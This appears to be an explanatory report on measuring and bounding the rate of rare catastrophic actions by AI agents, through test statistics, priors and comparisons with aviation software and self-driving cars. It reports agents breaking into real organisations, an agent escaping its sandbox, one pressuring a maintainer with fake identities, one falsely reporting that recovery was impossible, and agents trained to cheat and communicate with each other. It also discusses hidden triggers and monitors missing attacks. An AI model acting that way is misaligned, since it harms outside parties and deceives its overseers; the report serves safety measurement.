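# Whether training can rule out rare catastrophic behaviour by AI agents, and how to measure it

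## What does a one-in-ten-thousand chance per task mean?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a payment system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). At each step, the model receives the task and the record of all steps so far and produces an action, which ordinary software executes before returning the result to the model. An agent's bad action takes effect at once, unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which does harm only once a person acts on it.

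People give agents many kinds of work. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* mentions comparison shopping, forms and travel itineraries, and the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) adds contract negotiations with suppliers. Delegation has gone furthest in programming, where coding agents already write a large fraction of production code (the code behind live services), according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Much of this work is long-horizon, meaning that a task would take a skilled person hours or longer and requires many successive actions from an agent.

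Not having to check every action an agent takes saves people time. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the checking takes nearly three hours, perhaps as long as the job itself. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal to let agents respond first when software breaks at night and to wake an engineer only for something new. Tane has founded a company on the idea, but he expects most teams to decline.

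Delegating work to an AI agent can make sense even if the agent is flawed. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) compares it to hiring a financial adviser whose fees the client resents but whose competence is worth more than the fees. Delegating stops making sense if a single bad run among thousands does more damage than all the good runs did good (a run is one complete attempt at one task). One in 10,000 is an illustrative rate for such bad runs, not a measured one. It is rare enough that a tester could miss them, but common enough that they would happen every day in a large service.

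### Which actions count

A catastrophic action is one whose harm is severe and irreversible, under a definition that somebody fixes before the counting starts.

Harms from AI agents vary in severity. In a mild case, an agent skips an instruction, such as running the tests before saving its code, and the user loses a few minutes. It is worse if the agent deletes records, even if someone can restore them. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells one such case, in which the agent also wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A long outage is more serious, because customers can't recover the hours they lost even after the service returns. Deleting a production database, the live data on which a business runs, is worse still if there is no usable backup. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) lists this alongside leaks of sensitive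 data and irreversible payments. The most severe harms are attacks on outsiders, who never agreed to bear the risk. In July 2026, for example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The rate of catastrophic behaviour depends on how severe behaviour must be to count as catastrophic. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets the threshold very high, at behaviour that must never occur in the real world. This includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. A bank would set a far lower threshold for its own systems. Either threshold can work, but the rate under one is a poor guide to the rate under the other.

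Even a clear definition leaves some cases to settle, such as whether to count a run in which an agent deletes a database and then restores it. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) treats a run that breaks a safety constraint as unsafe even if the agent later repairs the damage. A definition that requires irreversible harm would exclude the same run. The paper also recognises harm that no single action causes, because a series of permitted actions can add up to an unacceptable state. Huang makes this point about approval prompts, where a user can approve dozens of commands one by one without ever approving the outcome.

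A tester also can't tell from a task's result whether the agent did something catastrophic along the way. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, some runs scored as "solved" included irreversible, destructive actions. The detector (the person, program or other model that decides whether a run contained a catastrophic action) therefore has to examine the whole run.

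### Mistakes, overreach and deliberate harm

The same deletion can have different causes. An agent may make a mistake, such as confusing the test database with the live one. It may overreach, pursuing the assigned task by means outside the scope the user intended. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, which tests frontier models, grades cases by how far the agent knowingly went beyond that scope and, separately, by what it did to conceal its actions. An agent could also cause damage deliberately, for an aim of its own. Misuse is a separate category, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026) defines by the malicious person behind it. It counts towards the rate only if the set of tasks includes malicious requests.

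Progress may affect these causes in opposite ways. Agents should make fewer mistakes as they become more competent, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that another danger grows. They consider an agent pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes that only roughly matches what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. The proof covers an idealised agent, and how closely real agents resemble it is an empirical question.

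Observers also disagree about which cause was at work in a given case. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, with the main differences being that the agents did not view humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. A break-in at an outside company is included in the count under either interpretation, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause.

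### One average, two very different agents

Let x be a task, and let p(x) be the probability that the agent takes at least one catastrophic action during a run of that task. The per-task rate is the average of p(x) over a stated set of tasks, with each task weighted by how often it comes up:

rate = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Here D(x) is the share of all tasks that are task x. The Alignment Research Center uses nearly the same quantity, the probability that a detector flags the model's action on an input drawn from a distribution. In its version the model returns one fixed action per input, so each input is either catastrophic or harmless. Agents usually have somewhat random outputs and work in changing surroundings, so p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

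An average risk of 1 in 10,000 per task can describe two different situations. In the first, every task carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. In the second, 9,999 tasks in 10,000 carry no risk, and the remaining one triggers the catastrophic action every time. The trigger could be a date, an odd file name or a particular combination of instructions.

Suppose a tester can afford 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one failure depends on how the tester spends them:

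| Test | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated in triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random tasks, once each | 63% | 63% |
| 500 random tasks, 20 times each | 63% | 5% |
| One random task, 10,000 times | 63% | 0.01% |

The first test cannot distinguish between the two worlds. In the first world, only the number of runs matters, not the variety of tasks. In the second, repeating the same task adds no information, so the tester needs varied tasks or a way to search for triggers.

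The two kinds of risk also need different remedies. Once someone finds a trigger, developers can train the model on it or block it, and users can avoid it. Until then, a firm whose daily work contains the trigger will see the failure every day while everyone else never sees it, and an attacker who discovers it first can cause the failure at will. Evenly spread risk has no particular input to fix, so it calls for measures that apply to every run, such as backups or a compulsory check before any irreversible action.

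An agent with hidden harmful aims could produce either pattern. The Alignment Research Center describes a system that avoids acting harmfully until it receives an input that testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. The Center also describes a system that acts harmfully with a constant, very low probability. Models usually spend longer in use than in training, so the second system could do nothing harmful during training and still act harmfully eventually.

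Most real systems probably sit between the extremes. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* sampled many answers to the same prompts and found some prompts far riskier than others. It tested questions to a chatbot, not long tasks, but there is no obvious reason to expect the risk to vary less across an agent's tasks.

### How a small rate adds up

Exposure is the number of tasks, or hours of agent work, over which failures could have occurred. If each task fails with probability p, it passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

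1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 per task, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over a hundred tasks, 9.5% over a thousand and 63% over ten thousand. The last figure is below 100% because some batches of 10,000 tasks contain two or three failures and others contain none. A service that handles a million tasks a day would average about 100 failures a day.

Much lower failure rates also add up over enough runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a scenario in which more than a billion people run agents continuously. At that scale, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per run produces many failures.

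Risk also compounds within a task. If each of 1,000 actions carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the whole task would carry a risk of 9.5%. To keep the task's risk at 1 in 10,000, each action's risk must be about 1 in 10 million, because very small probabilities nearly add up. The limit can be looser if most actions can do no lasting damage. If 990 of them only read files, the other ten could each carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000.

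The risk may change from one action to the next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes small early errors that cascade into severe failures later on, which would make the last part of a task the most dangerous. Toby Ord argued in a February 2026 blog post that the chance of failure per step declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proposes repeated runs to find out whether the risk rises or falls. That debate concerns ordinary failures, and catastrophic ones may follow a different pattern. The pattern hardly matters for the budget of 1 in 10,000, because the budget limits the sum of the risk over all the actions.

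*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* derives a version of the formula that does not assume independence. If the risk of a violation at each dangerous opportunity, given everything that has happened so far in a safe run, is always at least ε, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For any ε above zero, that chance approaches certainty as n grows.

Repeated attempts can be riskier than the simple formula implies if progress carries over from one to the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) models a dangerous project as a chain of k milestones, each with success probability p. An agent's chance of completing the project within B attempts is roughly B·p^k if every attempt starts from scratch, but roughly (B·p)^k/k! if finished milestones stay finished. With two milestones at 1 in 1,000 each and 100 attempts, keeping the progress raises the chance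 from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

Evaluators therefore need to choose the unit of exposure carefully. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks means 600 failures per million hours of work if each task takes ten minutes, but only one if each takes a hundred hours. It can also be unclear where a run begins and ends. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that a system may store results and reuse them later, and that agents may interact, possibly by chance.

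### Why copies may fail together

Ten thousand copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistakes than ten thousand employees, who differ in training and habits. The copies differ only in their instructions, their surroundings and the randomness of their outputs. If one copy misreads a certain backup script, others that encounter it will probably misread it too, and a single software update can give that script to all of them on the same morning. Failures that occur together because runs share a model, a task or a cause are called correlated failures.

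*How are AI agents used?* lists similar training as one reason agents' actions are often more correlated than the human actions they replace, but calls the resulting risks to society mostly theoretical so far. The Hugging Face attack shows how shared training can be a common cause. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models responsible to cheat and communicate with each other.

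At a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean about 100 failures every day. If failures are correlated, the same average could instead mean none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. A month of testing would probably miss this second pattern. It would also be harder to recover from, because engineers who can restore 100 databases in a day cannot restore 10,000.

### Tasks, permissions and safeguards

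A rate applies only to the agent and setting in which it was measured. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for tests, in 1.5% of test runs. The tests were adversarial, and the model could not complete the task any other way, so we can't assume the same rate for ordinary office work.

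*ANCHOR* (2026) shows how much the choice of test can affect the result. On its severity scale, scores of 40 to 55 mean harm to an organisation, and scores above 70 mean a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. When an auditing agent joined the test, scores rose for all eight models, and three of them scored above 70 in 78–83% of runs. These percentages don't measure how often everyday tasks end in disaster.

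Permissions matter because an agent without write access to a database cannot delete it, even if it badly misreads its instructions. Safeguards also matter, because the same model may have a different rate when a person confirms every deletion than when nobody does. A rate applies only to a particular set of tasks, permissions and safeguards, so a usable claim would read something like "below 1 in 10,000 on this firm's software maintenance tasks, with write access to the test database only and human confirmation of every deletion".

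The set of tasks is the hardest condition to specify. Herrmann and colleagues show that trusting an agent with every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment with the user's values, while delegating particular kinds can be rational even with considerable misalignment. This favours a narrow, explicit list of tasks. But they also observe that a more capable agent will face problems that its user would not have, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A tester who builds the list from records of what people used to do will miss these problems.

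## How many test runs would bound the rate?

A tester can run an agent on many tasks and count the catastrophic actions. If none occur, the rate could still be above zero, because an agent with a low enough rate will usually complete the test without one. But the tester can rule out rates so high that a test with no catastrophic actions would be unlikely. The highest rate that remains plausible is the upper bound.

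Let p be the per-task rate. If the tester picks each task at random from the stated set and the runs are independent, n runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester needs the n at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1 in 10,000, n is 29,956. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. This also means that n clean runs bound the rate at about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a side effect. By this rule, 300 clean runs bound the rate at 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%.

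Higher confidence costs more runs, and so does any failure along the way. With one failure, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none, and find the n at which the sum falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

| Failures seen | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | about 46,050 |
| 1 | about 47,400 | about 66,400 |
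| 2 | about 63,000 | about 84,100 |

Some published formulas give slightly different numbers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. It uses a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted 5% error between a lower and an upper limit. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the upper limit is about 3.7/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 36,900 samples. A tester who needs only an upper limit can allot the whole 5% to it and use 3/n.

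The 95% confidence level is a property of the test rather than of any agent that passes it. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer tests 20 such agents, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the developer would be wrong to pick that one and claim 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Safe agents can fail too

The 29,956-run test often fails agents whose true rate is below the limit. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of a clean record. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent needs a true rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

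A tester can be fairer to good agents by running more tasks and accepting a few failures. For example, the tester could run about 194,000 tasks and pass any agent with 12 failures or fewer. An agent whose failure rate is at the limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but one at half the limit would have an 82% chance. Catastrophic failures in a sandbox don't harm customers, and 12 failures in 194,000 runs are better evidence of a low rate than none in 10,000.

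Common approximations are inaccurate with so few failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems against a target failure probability, gives the interval p̂ ± z·√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures, n is the number of runs and z depends on the confidence level. The formula is for large samples, and if no run fails, p̂ is zero and the interval has no width, however many tasks the tester ran. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects on similar grounds to well-known estimates of the test miles that self-driving cars need, because the bell curve behind them is inaccurate for low crash counts. For the test in the previous paragraph, the usual bell-curve formula gives about 124,000 runs instead of 194,000.

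The tester also has to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose a tester plans 29,956 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400 runs in the hope of seeing no more. Either length would be valid if fixed in advance, but extending the test gives an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit a second chance to pass. This raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and extending the test again after a second failure would raise it further.

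Some methods give a bound that holds whenever the tester stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives such a bound for a different quantity, the chance that the next failure is of a type the tester hasn't seen. The paper applies the method to records of AI agents at work, with failures sorted into 538 categories. In one experiment, the true share of unseen types fell slowly, from about 15% to below 10%. Unseen types matter when measuring a catastrophic rate because a detector built around known types of failure may miss a new one.

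### Time and money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, capped spending at $300 per problem in its FrontierMath Erdős test of September 2026. At $300 a run, 29,956 runs would cost about $9 million, and the fairer test with 194,000 runs about $58 million. The cap was for mathematics problems, so an agent's ordinary tasks could cost much less, and a task that takes days could cost more.

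A large AI developer could afford $9 million for an important model. If each run took five hours, a thousand copies of the agent working in parallel would finish the runs in about six days.

Long tasks are harder to find. In METR's task suite, only 5 of 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. A tester would have to repeat each of those five about 6,000 times to get 29,956 runs on tasks that long.

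Someone also has to judge the runs. A person who takes nearly three hours to check a run of 1,000 actions would need about 83,000 hours to check all 29,956 runs, or more than 40 years of full-time work. In practice, software or another model therefore does most of the checking.

### Repeating the same tasks

A second run of the same task usually adds less evidence than a run of a new one. Survey statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always end the same way. With m runs of each task, n runs are worth about

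n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent runs. Take 100 tasks with 300 runs each, and a modest correlation of 0.1. The 30,000 runs are worth about 970 independent ones, so a clean record bounds the rate only at about 0.3%, thirty times the limit.

The 0.3% figure assumes that a few tasks are dangerous and that the agent fails on each of those in one run out of ten. After 300 clean runs of a task, the tester can be practically certain that it isn't dangerous. But this covers only 100 tasks, so by the rule of three, up to 3% of all tasks could still be dangerous. Since the agent fails in a tenth of its runs on those tasks, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. The bound is tighter if the risk varies more smoothly from task to task. With a beta distribution, a standard model for such variation, the same test results give a bound of about 0.09%, which is still nine times the limit.

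Repeating the same tasks more times can't fix this, because at a correlation of 0.1, even unlimited runs on 100 tasks are equivalent to only 1,000 independent runs. Reaching the equivalent of 29,956 independent runs takes at least about 3,000 different tasks. The best design depends on how much a new task costs. The table uses assumed costs of $3,000 to build a task and $300 to run it once.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs | Total cost |
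|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 | $99 million |
| 10 | about 5,700 | about 57,000 | $34 million |
| 300 | about 3,100 | about 926,000 | $287 million |

Ten runs per task is close to the cheapest choice under these assumptions, but the correlation is uncertain. A tester can estimate it for common failures, but catastrophic ones may cluster more strongly, for example if they depend on a rare trigger. Tasks can also resemble one another, so a hundred tasks that all use the same mock payment site may amount to only a few different situations.

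### Missed failures and false alarms

A detector that misses some failures makes the agent look safer than it is. If it catches 80% of them, an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs appears to fail only once in 12,500. The required number of clean runs rises from 29,956 to about 37,400.

The tester therefore needs to know what share of failures the detector misses, and can estimate this by giving it runs known to contain a catastrophic action. If it catches all 30 of them, then by the rule of three it could still be missing nearly 10% of such cases. Allowing for that raises the requirement to about 33,100 runs. The final claim also depends on two separate 95% confidence statements, so the confidence that both are true is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. Planted failures may also be easier to detect than real ones, especially if an agent conceals what it did.

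False alarms inflate the estimated rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 runs. An agent at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce about one real case in those runs, so a tester who simply counted alarms would estimate its rate at about 1 in 1,000, ten times too high.

People can usually check the false alarms by hand, because 29,956 runs would produce only about 30. Missed failures are harder to correct, since nobody looks at the runs that the detector passed. It therefore makes sense to set the detector to flag too many runs and have people review them, as long as the reviewers don't get so used to false alarms that they dismiss a real failure.

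### Starting from a prior belief

A buyer may want to know how likely it is that this agent is safe, rather than how often the test would pass a bad one. Estimating that probability takes a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (beliefs about the rate held before the test) and updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for software that has run without a failure. They describe the prior with two numbers, a and b, the parameters of a gamma distribution with mean a/b. Their formula uses hours of operation, but for rare failures it works equally well with runs. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m runs also pass is

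((b + n) / (b + n + m))^a

An observer who starts in "complete ignorance" of the failure rate and sees n clean runs should put the chance that the next m runs are all clean at n/(n + m). After 29,956 clean runs, the chance that the next 29,956 are clean too is 50%. For a service that handles a million tasks a day, the chance of getting through the first day without a failure, after the same testing, is about 3%.

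The choice of prior changes how many clean runs a person needs to become 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000:

| Belief before the test | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Every order of magnitude from 1 in 100 million up to 1 is equally likely | about 6,000 |
| The rate is probably low, because a similar agent passed 20,000 runs (a = 1, b = 20,000) | about 10,000 |
| Jeffreys prior, a common default that leans towards extreme rates | about 19,200 |
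| Complete ignorance, as Littlewood and Strigini define it (a = 1, b = 0) | about 30,000 |
| The rate is probably around 1 in 1,000 (a = 3, b = 3,000) | about 60,000 |

The complete-ignorance prior gives the same number of runs as the rule of three. Littlewood and Strigini observe that classical and Bayesian answers generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong. That difference matters little if the agent is far from the limit, but at $300 a run it could mean that testing costs $18 million instead of $2 million.

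Before any testing, the prior in the top row already gives the agent even odds of meeting the limit, so it is less neutral than it looks. A developer could choose it for convenience, while a regulator could reasonably start from the bottom row. Reporting results under both priors would show how much of the conclusion comes from the runs.

A strong prior needs evidence of its own. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer with only a thousand hours of testing can conclude that the software will typically run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed that from the start. Littlewood and Strigini also consider a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, someone with no prior opinion should put the expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last five agents all met the limit, the expected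 chance that the sixth will too is 6/7, or about 86%, assuming it resembles the other five closely enough for the comparison to hold.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 copies were tested at once.

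They are pessimistic about testing for rates much lower than 1 in 10,000 tasks. They call failure rates below 1 in 10 million per hour "ultrareliability", and rates between that and 1 in 1,000 per hour "moderate reliability". If an agent's tasks take an hour each, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per task is in the moderate range, where testing is expensive but possible. Testing for a limit of one in a billion per task would be impractical, because it would take three billion clean runs and cost about $900 billion at $300 each.

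Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of operation.

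A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the system for a long time afterwards without failure. The same applies when a developer retrains an agent after a failure. The retrained model may be better, but the earlier clean runs came from a different model, and how much evidence they provide about the new one is a separate problem.

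#### Combining several safeguards

Engineers also tried to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. Testing each version to one failure in a million takes far fewer runs than testing the combined system to three in a trillion.

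Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never speak to each other tend to fail on the same ones.

An agent's failure rate can also be multiplied by a separate monitor's, but only with some knowledge of how their failures overlap. Suppose an agent attempts a catastrophic action in at most 1% of test runs, and a monitor misses at most 1% of example attempts. A tester could establish each figure with about 300 clean trials. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent's real attempts could be exactly the ones that the monitor misses, particularly if both use the same underlying model. Without knowing the overlap, the tester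 can only conclude that the combined rate is at most 1%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an example of how this can go wrong in a task with several stages. Suppose an agent's success at a dangerous project depends on a single hidden condition, which holds in a fraction r of cases. Tests of two stages would each show a success rate of r, and a tester who multiplied them would estimate r² for the whole project. The true rate is r, because the condition that lets the agent through the first stage also lets it through the second. If r is 1%, the tester would underestimate the danger by a factor of 100.

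Even without a hidden condition, how much a clean record rules out depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. The paper considers a dangerous project with four stages, where the agent failed all ten of its attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record is enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the project is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts.

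Later work on software safety has not removed these limits. Bishop writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that prior testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but in practice not tightly enough for systems such as aircraft electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

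More elaborate calculations do not necessarily help either. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini discusses expensive analyses that are "so often wrong" in concluding that accidents are improbable enough to permit operation. A small chance that the analysis is mistaken can matter more than the tiny rate it produces. If there is a 1% chance that a test overlooked a class of tasks on which the agent fails one time in ten, that possibility alone contributes an expected failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on those tasks.

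### Test miles and human drivers

Self-driving cars are a closer parallel to agents, because their developers had human drivers' safety record as a benchmark. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

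Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to have an even chance of proving it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. These estimates rely on a bell curve approximation, which is less of a problem here than with a handful of failures, because a fleet driving that far would see dozens of deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that measuring a rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. For an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs, that means about 960,000 runs.

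Ten years later, one fleet has reached or nearly reached the first of these distances. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The cars drove most of that distance in commercial service, not in testing before release. Kalra foresaw this in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), writing that widespread deployment would be the true test.

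However, a Tucson news report, *Data*, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong, but the human rate also includes deaths in which a driver did nothing wrong. If this death counts, the required distance rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

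Rates of more common events are easier to compare. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In a separate study of 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, but 4% more in Austin. A good average for an AI agent can likewise hide settings where it does worse.

The human crash rate is also an imperfect baseline. People don't report every crash, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate by 32%. Kalra and Paddock note that the human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that the average human drives an older car with fewer sensors, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic braking.

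Human drivers set a demanding standard for agents. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile trip carries a risk of about 1 in 9 million, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 per trip would be about 900 times worse. The comparison is fair only if the harms are similar, and most catastrophic actions by an office agent would cause financial loss rather than deaths. For those, a better comparison would be the share of maintenance tasks in which a human engineer destroys a production database. There may be no reliable figure for this, because employers rarely count how many tasks their staff complete without disaster.

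Deployment could provide the missing data even faster for agents than it did for cars. A service with a million tasks a day completes 29,956 of them in about 43 minutes. The tasks come from real users, so the tester doesn't have to guess what users will ask for. But any failures that occur before the developer has enough data to bound the rate would harm customers.

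## How often have agents taken seriously harmful actions so far?

Most published counts come from cybersecurity tests, in which a developer or testing body asks an agent to break into a simulated system with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Several of the most serious known cases of 2026 happened in such tests, but the conditions differ greatly from ordinary work. Tests on everyday tasks come closer but mostly count milder failures.

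### Six runs out of 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, although the intended targets were all fictional. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents, one for each organisation.

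In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that its target was real but carried on. In the fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

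All six runs used test environments from one outside partner, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training, but not the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public release. Anthropic states that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the count is weak evidence of how often the released products would behave this way.

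Whether the six runs count as catastrophic depends on the definition. All six would count under a definition based on unauthorised access to live systems, but none would under one that requires the permanent loss of a business's data. Even without such a loss, a company can't undo the copying of its data, though it can replace stolen credentials.

Six runs in 141,006 is a rate of 1 in 23,501. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800. Even the higher rate is below 1 in 10,000, so a reader might conclude that Claude meets that limit.

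But the runs were not independent. Four of them hit the same company because the fictional target in that test shared its name with a real website. All six depended on an internet connection that was supposed to be closed. The table shows how the interval widens if incidents or misconfigurations, rather than runs, are treated as the independent events, assuming each affects as many runs on average as it did here.

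| Independent event | Number seen | 95% interval for the rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| An affected run | 6 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| An incident | 3 | 1 in 114,000 to 1 in 8,000 |
| A misconfigured partner | 1 | 1 in 930,000 to 1 in 4,200 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because all six runs needed an open connection to reach a real company. Its range extends to more than twice the limit. That range may still be too narrow, since the next misconfiguration could affect far more than six runs.

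The denominator is also doubtful. Anthropic writes that most of its cybersecurity evaluations use environments without an internet connection, so many of the 141,006 runs may have had no real chance to fail. If only 1,000 of them had an open connection, the rate among those would be 0.6%, or sixty times the limit. Clean runs in a sealed environment are good evidence that the seal works, but they don't show how the agent would behave without it.

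The numerator, the count of harmful runs, could be too low. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, and the two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Correcting the count would require knowing what share of harmful runs the July review missed.

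Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Closing the connection fixes an operational failure, but a willingness to do harm could also show up in other work. However, Anthropic adds that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles.

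### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a much higher rate in a much smaller test. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so its figure counts attempts, unlike Anthropic's count of successful break-ins.

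The overall rate is 8.2%, but the models differed:

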